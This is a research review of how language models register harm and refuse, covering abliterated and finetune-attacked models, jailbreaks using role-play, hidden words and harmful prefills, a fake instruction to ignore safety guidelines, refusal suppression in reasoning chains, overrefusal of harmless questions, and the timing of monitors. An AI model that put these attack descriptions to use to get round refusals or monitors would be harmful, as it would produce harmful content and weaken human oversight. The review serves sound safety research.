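Zhao and colleagues finetuned models to accept harmful instructions, as an attacker might. The finetuning changed the models' behaviour but had minimal impact on the internal harm signal. A model trained to comply can thus still distinguish the requests it used to refuse.

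Removing refusal by other means gives a similar result. Hobbyists publish "abliterated" models, with weights edited to remove the refusal direction. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, measured how well a harm direction separates harmful from harmless requests in such models. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In four model families, the AUROCs for the abliterated versions were within 0.003 of those for the ordinary chat versions.

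*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) trained a probe on each original model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied it unchanged after a finetuning attack. Across 72 test conditions, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.750 to 0.995, so harmful requests still tended to score higher than harmless ones. But the attack often shifted all the scores together, leaving most of them on one side of the original threshold. With that threshold, the probe was right at most 60% of the time in 49 of the 72 conditions.

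The same work suggests that safety training has little to do with this resilience. Base models without such training separated the requests with an AUROC of 0.907 to 0.944, compared with 0.946 to 0.976 for their safety-trained counterparts. If the harm signal comes mostly from pretraining, that would help explain why a short round of finetuning aimed at refusal fails to erase it. It would also mean that a high AUROC after an attack doesn't show that the model still uses the signal.

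### Real harm and frightening words

Harmful requests tend to contain words such as "kill" and "bomb", so an apparent harm signal, or a refusal, may be a response to those words. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) tested this by varying harm and frightening wording separately across four groups of requests. Two groups came from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful instructions, which Kwon divided by whether they contained trigger words. The third came from XSTest, whose questions sound dangerous but are harmless, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). The fourth contained ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset.

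Each group had 120 requests. Kwon fixed the list of trigger words in advance and recorded how often Qwen2.5-1.5B refused and a harm probe's score, which ranges from 0 to 1.

| Requests | Refused | Average harm score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, frightening words | 100% | 0.983 |
| Harmful, no frightening words | 100% | 0.982 |
| Harmless, frightening words | 59% | 0.225 |
| Harmless, no frightening words | 8% | 0.035 |

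Trigger words made no difference to either measure among the harmful requests, but the model refused all of these, so the words could not have raised the refusal rate. Kwon repeated the test on SmolLM2, which refuses less. It refused 66% of harmful requests with trigger words and 59% of those without, but only 12% of the harmless ones that sounded frightening. In both models, whether a request was harmful mattered far more than how it was worded.

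The 59% in the third row probably overstates the effect of frightening words on Qwen, because the two harmless groups came from different datasets, which differ in more than vocabulary. Kwon treats the figure as an upper bound.

These results led Kwon to withdraw an earlier conclusion that refusal uses a feature separate from harm. That conclusion came from an analysis of XSTest, in which the directions for harmful content and refusal had a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in deep layers. But most mismatches between harm and refusal in XSTest are refusals of harmless questions that sound frightening. The "refusal direction" from that data therefore partly represented frightening words, which lowered its similarity to the harm direction. When the test varied harm and frightening wording separately, refusal depended mainly on harm.

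The withdrawn figure is about the same as the one for Llama 2 in Zhao and colleagues' slides. Their main evidence is the reply inversion task, so this doesn't refute them, but it does show that a low cosine proves little by itself. The choice of examples can make two directions nearly perpendicular, and refusal can depend heavily on harm even when the angle is wide.

Kwon's table also makes the division between the two positions less clear. The harm probe read activations at the last token of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found that requests cluster by refusal. If harm were no longer readable there, the harmless requests that Qwen refused should have scored about as high as the harmful ones. They can't have, because they averaged at most 0.38, the figure needed to produce the overall average of 0.225 if every harmless question that Qwen answered had scored zero. Information about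 harm is evidently still present at the end of the prompt, though refusal has more influence on how the activations cluster.

### Directions that depend on how researchers look

Llorente-Saguer's comparison of two measuring protocols raises a more general problem with angles. Both protocols looked for a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests, in the same layer of the same model. One used the highest value that each number in the activation reached across all the prompt's tokens. The other used only the last token, as Arditi and colleagues did to find the refusal direction.

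In four small chat models, the resulting directions were on average 73 degrees apart, but both separated the requests almost perfectly, with an average AUROC of 0.99. Removing the last-token direction from the activations barely affected detection under the other protocol. Llorente-Saguer concludes that probing finds a direction specific to the protocol rather than a unique feature that the model uses.

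Zhao and colleagues' two directions also come from different positions, so the measurement may account for part of the angle between them. Llorente-Saguer still regards the new results as support for Zhao and colleagues' separation of harm from refusal, mainly because the harm signal survives abliteration. The measurements can't determine whether the 73-degree angle arises because the two protocols measure one feature differently or because they measure two different features.

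*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) gives a reason to expect wide angles of this kind. In the four models tested, activations varied along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions at the template token where a model is about to begin its answer, compared with more than 33 at tokens within the text. A direction taken from the request and one taken from the template are therefore likely to look unrelated, even if the model uses one to compute the other.

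A harm score measured at the last token of a request may depend on which word or punctuation mark the request ends with. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), which compares models across training runs, reports that the identity of that token explained the scores along the harm direction in 71 of 75 runs.

Common datasets make this more likely. Llorente-Saguer found that every AdvBench request ended in a full stop while Alpaca instructions almost never did, so a classifier that checked only the final punctuation could separate them with an AUROC above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation before taking measurements. Without that precaution, a "harmfulness" direction taken at the final token could largely be a full-stop direction. But adding a full-stop direction seems unlikely to make a model answer that baking a cake could cause harm. The reply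 inversion task therefore supports Zhao and colleagues' central claim against this objection in a way that the clusters do not.

### Comparing models that disagree

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, found another way to separate a judgement of the request from a plan to refuse it, using the fact that different models often refuse different requests. A harm score that reflects the request should be much the same in a model that refuses and a model that answers, while one that reflects the plan should vary with whether each model refuses.

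For any two models, A and B, Mishra and colleagues took only the requests that one refused and the other answered. They calculated π(A), the probability that A's harm score is higher for a request A refused than for one A answered, and did the same for B. The test statistic is

Π = π(A) + π(B) − 1

Suppose the two models rank the requests identically, and π(A) is 0.6. B answered every request that A refused, so π(B) must be 0.4 and Π is zero. If each model's score instead follows its own refusals, both probabilities might be 0.7, and Π would be 0.4. For comparison, Π was 0.45 on one set of requests and 0.49 on another when the score was the probability that the model's first word would be a refusal, which is a direct reading of its plan.

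Across 15 models from four developers, harm scores from the end of the request were largely shared between models and independent of each one's decision. Scores from the last template token followed each model's own refusals. These results are good evidence for the split that Zhao and colleagues reported. They cover many more models and come from a method that doesn't rely on the angle between two directions.

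A regression supported the same conclusion, because the model's refusals were less closely tied to a score read from its own activations than to the output of a separate safety classifier. With the true harm label and the other models' refusals held fixed, the end-of-request score from the detector Zhao and colleagues built from their clusters had a coefficient of 0.32 for predicting the model's own refusals. The safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, has no access to the model's activations and had a coefficient of 0.64.

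Mishra and colleagues note that their tests would miss any part of a refusal plan that all the models share. They also found that the end-of-request signal weakens on reworded requests, where it detected harm no better than classifiers that see only the text. The signal may therefore be only a summary of how harmful the wording looks, not a judgement of the request, but such a summary is still different from a plan to refuse.

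### Separable signals, connected mechanisms

Despite these challenges, the evidence still supports the claim that a model has separate signals for harm and refusal, and that one can change without the other. The reply inversion task and the comparison of disagreeing models support this by quite different methods. The harm signal also persists in models that no longer refuse.

The evidence does not support two fully distinct mechanisms for judging harm and refusing. Steering with the harmfulness direction causes refusals, and Yeo and colleagues weakened refusal features by turning down harm features upstream. Reblitz-Richardson's experiments on OLMo-3 also suggest that refusal depends on the harm signal. In 42 matched pairs of requests, Reblitz-Richardson copied part of the activations from one request to the other, starting with a single harm direction and then adding more of the model's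 representation of moral content. Copying more changed the model's moral judgements further, but the effect on refusal levelled off at about what the harm direction alone had produced.

Even so, about three quarters of what drove refusal in OLMo-3 lay outside the moral content. When Reblitz-Richardson removed the refusal direction, the refusal rate in the test fell from 25% to zero, while the score for moral judgement fell only from 0.75 to 0.73. The link between moral content and refusal also varies between model families. In a less thorough check, refusal in Llama-3.1-8B appeared to use moral content more broadly, and the result for Qwen2.5-7B was inconclusive.

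The connection between recognizing harm and refusing can work better for some requests than for others. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) describes a multilingual model that detects harm in its middle layers in much the same way across languages, yet refuses more reliably in some languages than in others. The change in activations that accompanies refusal was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer, and its magnitude grew from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18. The harm signal was still stronger in English than in the Indic languages tested, which may explain part of the gap in refusals.

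If the weak point is the connection between recognizing harm and refusing, training might strengthen it directly. *HARC* (2026) introduces a finetuning method that couples the harmfulness and refusal directions in both the prompt and the response, and reports better safety with no loss of general ability.

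## How long before the refusal does the model register harm?

A harm signal can appear a few layers before a refusal, or dozens of sentences before it if the model writes out its reasoning. No study has measured all of these gaps in one model, and each method measures the gap between different start and end points.

### Across layers

Li and Harris (2026), in *SafeDepth*, studied versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that skip some of its 32 layers to save computation. These models are convenient for measuring the lag before refusal because researchers can switch a single layer on or off without changing anything else.

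A linear probe trained separately at each layer used the activation at the last input token to classify prompts as harmful or harmless. By layer 16, halfway through the model, the probe separated the two with an AUROC of 0.946. Yet for 62 of 200 harmful prompts, the layer 20 probe classified the prompt as harmful and the model still gave a harmful answer.

Li and Harris then switched a single later layer on or off while the model processed a prompt. One prompt asked for a fake news report about a government disaster, and the layer-16 probe scored it as clearly harmful. The model refused with layer 21 on and wrote the report with it off. When another prompt asked for an exposé built on unverified online claims, the model refused with layer 20 on and complied with it off. In both cases harm was readable at layer 16, but whether the model refused still depended on a computation four or five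 layers later.

Skipping one layer turned six of 176 refusals, about 3%, into harmful answers. Restoring a layer turned only one harmful answer into a refusal. For most prompts, no single later layer was decisive, either because other layers made up for the missing one or because the model was already set to refuse. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

The count of 62 may also be too high for an ordinary model, because skipping layers makes a model less safe in general. On harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, a public set that includes many jailbreaks, the full model gave harmful answers 8.33% of the time, compared with 41.67% for a layer-skipping version called FlexiDepth. Running all of FlexiDepth's layers while it generated the answer lowered its rate to 36.4%, and running them all while it processed the prompt lowered it to 9.6%. Much of the computation behind a refusal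 therefore seems to happen before the first word of the answer. Running all the layers on the prompt also raised refusals of harmless XSTest questions from 12.0% to 27.6%, so some of the improvement came from refusing more often in general.

The signal may be readable well before layer 16. In *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (USENIX Security 2026), Liu, He and colleagues trained probes on seven open-weight models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The probes read the last token of the prompt, before the model had generated anything, and their accuracy reached 99%. In Qwen3-4B, they separated the two kinds of prompt well from the first layer onwards.

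A probe that works after one layer probably relies on vocabulary, because the model has combined very little context by then. The training data also make this likely, since the harmful prompts came from descriptions of sexually explicit images and the harmless ones described scenes at home. Liu and colleagues matched the structure of the two sets, but one pair has "three friends with red hair" in the harmless text and "three hot redheads" in the harmful one. They acknowledge that accurate probes don't show that a model understands malicious intent or uses the features the probes detect.

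Their tests with disguised requests are more informative. Wrapping harmful prompts in role-play and similar framings cut refusals by 41% but reduced the performance of probes in the middle layers by only 6%. The signal the probes detect, whatever it represents, mostly remained even when the framing made the model refuse less often.

Liu and colleagues also tried to locate where the disguise takes effect. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, they compared the activations for original and disguised versions of a prompt. The similarity was stable through the middle layers and dropped below 0.6 after layer 25, which they interpret as a late override of the refusal. But the last layers prepare the next word, and a refusal begins with different words from a role-play answer. The activations would therefore diverge there even if an earlier layer had determined whether the model refuses.

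A forum post by Hoffend (2025), a student researcher, reports a similar late decline in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Hoffend wrote 300 sets of three prompts: a harmless request, a harmful variant and a harmless paraphrase. The score at each layer was the harmless request's distance from the harmful variant minus its distance from the paraphrase. For plain harmful requests, the score peaked at layers 75 to 77 of 80 and fell 6 to 13% by the end. For jailbreaks, it peaked at layer 66 and fell 51%.

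This study is exploratory. Hoffend did not test harmless requests in jailbreak formatting, so the unusual formatting alone could explain the difference. Hoffend also did not use an intervention to test whether the decline causes compliance. The choice of prompts is another problem. In one jailbreak set, the "harmless" request was "How do I break into a car?" and the harmful variant was the same question after a fake system instruction to ignore safety guidelines. The distance between the two may shrink only because the late layers represent them as the same question.

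Hoffend's peaks come much later than the layer at which Li and Harris could already detect harm, but the two results are compatible. A probe can separate two groups as soon as they differ reliably, even if the distance between them keeps growing for another 60 layers.

### While the model reads the request

The clearest measurement across tokens comes from *What the model knows but does not say* (Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues, 2026), which tested Gemma-3-27B, a general-purpose model, on medical requests. The model received 20 unsafe requests, such as requests to fabricate trial data or withhold information from patients, and 20 ordinary clinical questions. It refused 14 of the unsafe requests and complied with the other six.

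They read the model's activations with a natural language autoencoder, which turns an activation into a written description. They used a published version without further training and applied it at layer 41 of 62, to every token of the request and of the answer. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, then labelled each description as neutral, as a safety or ethical concern, or as an explicit refusal, without access to the original request. A label counted for a request if it appeared at any token.

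| Signal in the descriptions | Refused requests | Unsafe requests the model complied with |
|---|---|---|
| Safety concern while reading the request | 11 of 14 | 6 of 6 |
| Refusal language while reading the request | 5 of 14 | 0 of 6 |
| Refusal language while answering | 14 of 14 | 0 of 6 |

None of the 20 ordinary questions produced a safety concern while the model read them, so the concern separated unsafe requests from ordinary ones. It did not predict refusal, because it appeared for every request that the model went on to answer harmfully. Refusal language did separate refusals from harmful answers, but mostly after the answer had begun, and it clustered at the start of the answer.

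Hauke and colleagues conclude that the commitment to refuse appears to form only during generation, but it must form slightly earlier when the answer opens with a refusal. Whatever makes the first word a refusal must already be present at the last token of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues could distinguish refused from answered requests. The autoencoder may describe this information as a refusal only after the model has begun to write one.

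The sample is very small. A 95% confidence interval for 11 of 14 runs from about 52% to 92%. Zero false alarms in 20 questions is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 16%, which would be far too high for a hospital system that handles thousands of questions a day. The ordinary questions were also easy to tell apart from the unsafe ones, and Hauke and colleagues expect the signal to flag harmless but sensitive clinical material too.

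The describing model may also have added its own judgement of harm, a known failure of such tools. The ordinary questions only partly address this, because a describing model making its own judgement would also report no harm in them.

All 20 unsafe requests stated their purpose openly, so the lag measured on them may not apply to hidden requests. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), the tested models responded safely 100% of the time when a harmful request appeared word for word in the input, but only 52% to 60% of the time, depending on the kind of inference needed, when they had to piece the same request together from fragments. With about 64,000 tokens of other text around the material, the averages were 95% for explicit requests and 42% for inferred ones. The paper measured answers rather than activations, so the models may have recognised the assembled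 request and answered anyway, or never recognised it.

### In models that reason before they answer

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought, often dozens of sentences long, before its answer. The model could decide to refuse before, during or at the end of this reasoning. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* tested this by having four open-weight models write five chains of thought for each of 1,946 prompts, and then five answers from each chain. Answers to the same prompt varied much less when they came from the same chain. The reasoning therefore affects whether the model refuses, and the outcome is not always fixed before the reasoning begins.

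To find where the outcome settles, the researchers cut each chain after its first sentence, then after its second, and so on. They let the model finish ten times from each cut. If all ten completions ended the same way, the text before that cut had settled the outcome.

In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained to imitate the reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence of the chain of thought often determined whether the model refused. When given a prompt asking for instructions on identity theft, the model refused in all 15 trials if its chain of thought began by noting that someone was asking it how to commit this crime. When the chain began "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft", its answers averaged 0.98 on a compliance scale from 0 to 1. The same openings had a similar effect on another small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

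The researchers chose 32 prompts per model for which different chains of thought led to opposite outcomes, so this finding doesn't cover prompts that the model always refuses or always answers. Even on its selected prompts, gpt-oss-20b settled on an outcome gradually as it reasoned. OpenAI had trained that model to reason about written safety rules, while the distilled model had learned by copying finished text. The two also differ in size, so the cause of the contrast is uncertain.

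The method shows when the outcome settles but not when the model registers harm. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe on 256 examples to tell refusals of harmful AdvBench requests from answers to ordinary conversations. They then used it to score the model's internal state at every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the chain of thought.

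In models that did poorly on safety tests, the score rose, levelled off about as high as in safer models, and then dropped abruptly at the template tokens that close the reasoning. Safer models, such as Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop. When the researchers cut the reasoning short and inserted the closing tokens early, the drop was smaller and the model refused more often.

Yin and colleagues traced the drop to a small number of attention heads, the parallel units that bring information from earlier tokens into the current one. Switching off 3% of the heads reduced the rate of harmful answers to below 10%. They then finetuned two distilled models on the 700 examples with the largest drops. On JailbreakBench, a public set of harmful requests, the rate of harmful answers fell from 32.0% to 5.0% in one model and from 31.2% to 3.0% in the other. Both results support the idea that something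 at the end of the reasoning suppresses a refusal the model could otherwise have produced.

The probe could equally have learned to detect harm as the intention to refuse, which is what Yin and colleagues say its score measures, because in its training data every refused request was harmful and every answered one was harmless. Results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which appears in both studies, are a reason to prefer the harm interpretation. If the model's first sentence of reasoning can commit it to compliance, a score that stays high until the last few tokens is unlikely to be tracking that decision. The high score would then reflect recognition of harm, and the drop would mark where the activations start to reflect the coming answer instead. The two studies used different prompts, so this is only a plausible way to reconcile them.

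Sometimes the conflict is visible in the model's written reasoning. *HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) labels 56,931 sentences from 1,018 harmful chains of thought by four open-weight models. One of its 16 labels, "refusal suppression", marks sentences where the model recognises that it should refuse but continues anyway. Others mark sentences that recast the request as permissible or attribute a harmless motive to the user. People labelled 691 sentences, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 used these as examples to label the full set.

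Models usually did not argue past a stated concern before starting on a harmful task. Kakkar and colleagues found the first sentence in each chain that carried out part of the task, and looked at the five sentences before it. In 70% of the chains with such a sentence, none of those five mentioned a safety concern or made an excuse for complying. A concern could have appeared earlier in the text, or only in the activations, which this analysis did not examine.

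These labels can't be used to time recognition as it happens, because some depend on later sentences. A warning that an activity is illegal counts as acknowledging risk if a refusal follows, but as "performative safety" if harmful instructions follow. The dataset also contains only chains that another group had judged at least partly harmful, so it can't show how often a stated concern leads to a refusal.

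### Current frontier models

All the timing studies above used open-weight models, whose activations anyone can read. For the strongest proprietary models, similar evidence might appear in system cards, the reports that developers publish about their tests of new models. Anthropic reports in its card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model tends to raise concerns about a request's end goal earlier in a conversation than previous models did. This is a change in visible behaviour, and the internal signal could have appeared at the same time as before. Anthropic also found in tests that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but this measures how often the model fails, not when it registers harm.

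The closest internal evidence on Claude comes from Anthropic, which used the Jacobian lens to find that words related to safety become more likely while the model is still processing the user's message. This indicates roughly when the model recognizes harm but doesn't measure how much later a refusal forms.

### Comparing the lags

A lag measured in layers can't be added to a lag measured in tokens, because every token passes through every layer. A five-layer gap therefore occurs within each token of a forty-token gap. The studies also differ in which events they use to mark the start and end of the lag.

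| Study | Evidence of recognition | Evidence of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Harris | Probe score at layer 16 | Answer changes when one later layer is switched on or off |
| Hauke and colleagues | Safety concern in a written description of an activation | Refusal language in such a description |
| *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* | Not measured | Repeated completions reach the same outcome |
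| Yin and colleagues | High probe score during the reasoning | The same probe's score at the end of the reasoning |

A signal's position in the text can also be a misleading guide to when it appears. A safety concern that appears "while the model reads the request" is early in the text, but not necessarily early in time. A model usually processes all the tokens of a request together, one layer after another, so it finishes layer 16 for the last token before it starts layer 41 for the first. A signal at layer 16 on the final word would therefore be available sooner than one at layer 41 on the opening word.

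A hypothetical but realistic 32-layer model that writes 50 tokens per second would spend 20 milliseconds on each token, or about 0.6 milliseconds per layer. A lag of five layers would then last about three milliseconds, while a chain of thought of 500 tokens would last ten seconds.

Liu and colleagues report that their detector takes about 50 milliseconds per prompt, which is too slow to finish within the three-millisecond gap. It can still be used because the system can hold back the first word of the answer until the check is complete. An outside monitor only has to finish before the user sees harmful text, whichever layer the refusal forms in.

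Only a mechanism built into the model's own computation can use the lag between layers. Li and Harris propose a system that does this by choosing which layers to run for each token. On WildJailbreak, it gave harmful answers 30.21% of the time, less often than FlexiDepth but far more often than the full model.

The autoencoder that Hauke and colleagues used is much slower than a probe because it writes a description for every token. They applied it after the model had finished answering, and they suggest live monitoring of requests for future research. A hospital could wait for such a check before releasing an answer, but this would noticeably delay every exchange.

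Reasoning models give a monitor the most time to act, provided that the user doesn't see the reasoning as the model writes it. Yin and colleagues' results suggest that the monitor should start checking as soon as the reasoning begins, because in the less safe models the score was high for most of the reasoning but had dropped by the last few tokens. A monitor that reads only the text would have less warning, since most of the chains that Kakkar and colleagues studied reached their first harmful step with no safety concern stated nearby.

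## Why do some refusals come only after the answer has begun?

Most refusals come at the start of the answer. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) gave seven open-weight models 2,650 prompts, three quarters of them from WildJailbreak. A classifier reading the last token of the prompt predicted refusal with an AUROC of at least 0.992. A small share of the refusals did not open with a familiar refusal phrase, and only 4.3% of those began as if the model were complying and declined later, or roughly four in every thousand refusals overall. The true rate may be higher, because the models wrote at most 128 tokens and the classifiers that labelled the answers may not have counted refusals that came after harmful details.

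Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced one such answer from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The prompt asked how to make a bomb but hid the word "bomb", which the model had to work out from other words. Claude wrote the hidden word, then a sentence with some information on making a bomb, and then a sentence beginning "However", declining to give details. When the researchers asked the same question plainly, Claude refused from the first word.

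The model refused late because its harm features stayed weak until it had restated the request in its answer. The unfinished sentence then delayed the refusal further.

### A hidden word that the model had not put together

The attribution graph for the first word of the answer suggests that the model wrote the hidden word without first decoding it. Separate features responded to different pieces of the puzzle, and each raised the probability of outputs containing its piece. Their effects added up to the right word, but the model never combined the pieces into a representation of the word or its meaning. It had about a 10% chance of writing a garbled version instead, as one might expect if it had no representation of the whole word.

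The harm features therefore had almost nothing to respond to while the model read the request. At the assistant-start tokens, two features related to harmful requests or refusals were active at about 2% of their level on the plain question. A third, less specific feature reached 30%.

Once the word was part of the answer, the model could process it like any other word. Features for bombs, explosives and requests for instructions became active. But Lindsey and colleagues found only two plausible harm features active at that word, at about 30% and 10% of the maximum they reached on the plain question. The next few words came mainly from simple circuits for copying and grammar, and the graphs for those words contained no strong path towards a refusal.

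The researchers hypothesize that the model represented the topic and the request for instructions separately and failed to join them. Features for "making a bomb" became active only when the model wrote that phrase itself. The failure probably occurred in the attention step that should have connected the topic to the request.

A steering experiment tested this hypothesis by switching on a "make a bomb" feature at the hidden word, which raised the probability of "I" as the next word to 85%.

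This signal can therefore trigger an immediate refusal. But the researchers used ten times the level that the feature later reached on its own, so its absence may not fully explain the delay. The graphs aren't enough to determine whether it does.

### The pull of an unfinished sentence

By the end of the phrase that restated the request, two "making a bomb" features had reached roughly 80% of their level on the plain question. The model had a strong internal signal of the request by then, but it usually went on to give instructions. The table shows how the chance of a refusal changes over the course of the answer, using figures from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

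| Point in the answer | Chance of turning to a refusal |
|---|---|
| After the hidden word | Negligible |
| After the phrase restating the request | About 5% |
| After the first word of the instructions | About 30% |
| After the first ingredient | Under 1% at each step checked |
| At the start of the next sentence | 83% for "However", "I" or "But" |

These figures measure slightly different things. The 5% includes only refusals that start with the next word, while the 30% includes whole continuations in which the model avoided giving instructions. The last row counts words that typically open a refusal or a change of course.

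The rise to 30% makes sense grammatically, because after the first verb the model could still complete the clause with something vague and add that it would not go into detail. Once it had named an ingredient, it could no longer do this, and it almost always continued the list to the end of the clause or sentence.

At the start of the new sentence, "However" had a probability of 59%, and "I" and "But" had 12% each. In the graph, harmful-request features combined with features for the start of a sentence to promote "However". Another group of refusal features made "However" less likely and promoted "I", which would have begun a more direct refusal.

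The researchers then switched off the new-sentence features in two ways. When they held the attention patterns fixed, the probability of "I" rose to 81% and the model refused directly. When they let the attention patterns change, the model continued giving the instructions, with a probability of 98% for its most likely next word. The new-sentence features therefore seem to enable the refusal mainly by changing attention, which the attribution graphs do not capture. The model was also somewhat more likely to keep complying when its answer had no sentence breaks, which gives some behavioural support for their role.

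In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, Anthropic attributes the delay partly to "a tension between grammatical coherence and safety mechanisms". Anthropic also writes that the model recognised the dangerous request "well before" it changed course. In the detailed evidence, the gap is nine words, from the end of the restated request to "However". Until the model had restated the request, the problem was mostly that it had not recognised the danger.

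### The same pull towards refusing

The tendency to stay consistent can also make a model continue a refusal when the request was harmless. In the experiments with spaced-out letters that Anthropic reported in April 2025, Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked how to detect a bomb and refused to give advice about "creating explosives or weapons", which nobody had requested. It answered the same question when the disguise from the other case was used.

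The researchers built an attribution graph for the word "creating". Features for "bomb" combined with features for naming something harmful that the model would refuse. The answer had opened with "I do not provide", so it had to go on to name something the model won't provide. The model would more plausibly refuse to help make bombs than to help detect them.

Two interventions supported this account. When the researchers strongly suppressed the features for saying "bomb", the features for saying "making" fell to 1% of their original level. The model then declined to help with identifying or detecting particular people or groups. Claude does refuse such requests, but they have nothing to do with bombs. When the researchers suppressed the refusal features instead, the sentence continued with "bomb detection", which described the request correctly, although the model doesn't normally refuse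 it.

The model gave the false description because it had to finish a refusal it had already begun, so the description is weak evidence of why the refusal began. The researchers could not trace that cause. They speculate that the spaced-out letters resemble jailbreaks that the model learned to refuse in training, but they found no feature for obscured text that would support this.

### Safety training and the first few tokens

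Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) had already given a general reason why a model might not stop once it has started a harmful answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, they argued that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer and leaves the rest much as it was.

Researchers compared base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B on 330 harmful instructions. The chat models began about 96% of their answers with one of a few stock refusal phrases. The base version of Llama gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, but only 2.1% of the time when the researchers started its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". Pretraining had already taught the model how to continue a refusal, so safety training could achieve most of its effect by changing only the opening.

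To find out whether it does, Qi and colleagues took a set of harmful answers and measured the KL divergence between the two versions at each token:

D = Σ p(v) log(p(v) / q(v))

Here p(v) is the probability that the chat model gives to v as the next token, q(v) is the base model's probability, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. D is zero where the two models give the same probabilities. D was much higher over the first few tokens than later, so once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model's predictions were similar to the base model's.

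A made-up example shows why this is a weakness. Suppose a model produces the first token of a harmful answer 50% of the time, and completes the answer 90% of the time once that token has appeared. The chance of the whole answer is 0.5 × 0.9, or 45%. If training cuts the first probability to 0.1% and leaves the second unchanged, the chance of the whole answer falls to 0.09%. But if the first token does appear, for whatever reason, the model still completes the harmful answer 90% of the time.

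Ordinary training does little to correct this. People who write example answers don't start with harmful text and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that already opens with refusals almost never produces a harmful opening, so there is little to penalise. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) traces the problem to the unrealistic assumption that a well-trained model will always refuse immediately.

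As a remedy, Qi and colleagues finetuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on answers that start with up to 100 tokens of harmful text and then switch to a refusal. Before this training, the model completed a harmful answer 42.1% of the time when given its first five tokens, and 57.0% of the time when given the first 40. Afterwards the rates were 2.8% and 4.5%. The model's win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

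These findings can help explain why Haiku kept answering after its harm features became active, but more practice at stopping partway through an answer would not have helped it recognise the hidden word. Haiku did stop after one sentence, so its safety training evidently had some effect beyond the opening of its answers.

### Training models to turn back later

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why training has so little effect on later tokens. In standard finetuning, the push on the correct token's score is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If the first word of a refusal has a probability of 0.1, the push is 0.9. If a later word already has a probability of 0.95 because it follows naturally from the words before it, the push is only 0.05.

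Lyu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, finetuning leaves later tokens nearly unchanged if the base model is almost certain of them. In their measurements on two Llama models, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, but only to around 0.5. At that level, finetuning still has a substantial effect on later tokens, so the proof describes an idealised form of what happens.

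The same tendency can make a model abandon a refusal. When Lyu and colleagues inserted a short harmful passage partway through a refusal, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9b-it continued with harmful text more than 75% of the time. The researchers therefore finetuned Llama to recover from harmful text at any point in a refusal, and compared this with two other finetuning methods. The table shows how often each model continued harmfully after 100 tokens of harmful text, twice the length used in training.

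| Finetuning | Harmful text partway through a refusal | Harmful text at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 85.8% | 84.3% |
| Recovery from a harmful opening | 34.3% | 20.9% |
| Recovery from any point | 5.9% | 21.2% |

Qi and colleagues trained a model to recover from a harmful opening. This helped with both tests but carried over only partly to harmful text in the middle of an answer. Training on recovery from harmful text at any point closed much of that gap without doing noticeably worse on openings.

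*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts assistant-start tokens partway through an answer. Models become less likely to refuse as a harmful answer gets longer, but the inserted tokens restored refusal rates to nearly 100%. Activations at these tokens also separated harmful from harmless content far better than activations at the last word of the answer, and the separation improved as the harmful text grew. A model can therefore recognize harm more clearly while becoming less likely to act on that recognition. The inserted tokens may work somewhat like the new sentence in the Haiku case, by creating a point where a refusal is a natural continuation.

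Other groups have changed the training. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), training in stages suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly overall as standard preference training. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, reports a high KL divergence from the base model throughout answers to safety prompts and a low one on general prompts. A high divergence shows that training changed the later tokens, but it doesn't show that the model will break off a harmful answer. Tests such as those by Lyu and colleagues are more direct evidence of that.

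Safety reasoning that comes late may also fail to stop a harmful answer. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) tested a Qwen3 model on 384 harmful prompts, each with a harmful opening already supplied for the answer. The baseline model reasoned explicitly about safety in 145 answers, usually after producing harmful content, and 136 of those answers were harmful. A new training method raised the number of safe answers with such reasoning from 9 to 196, but 44.5% of the attacks still succeeded.

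### How far the Haiku case generalises

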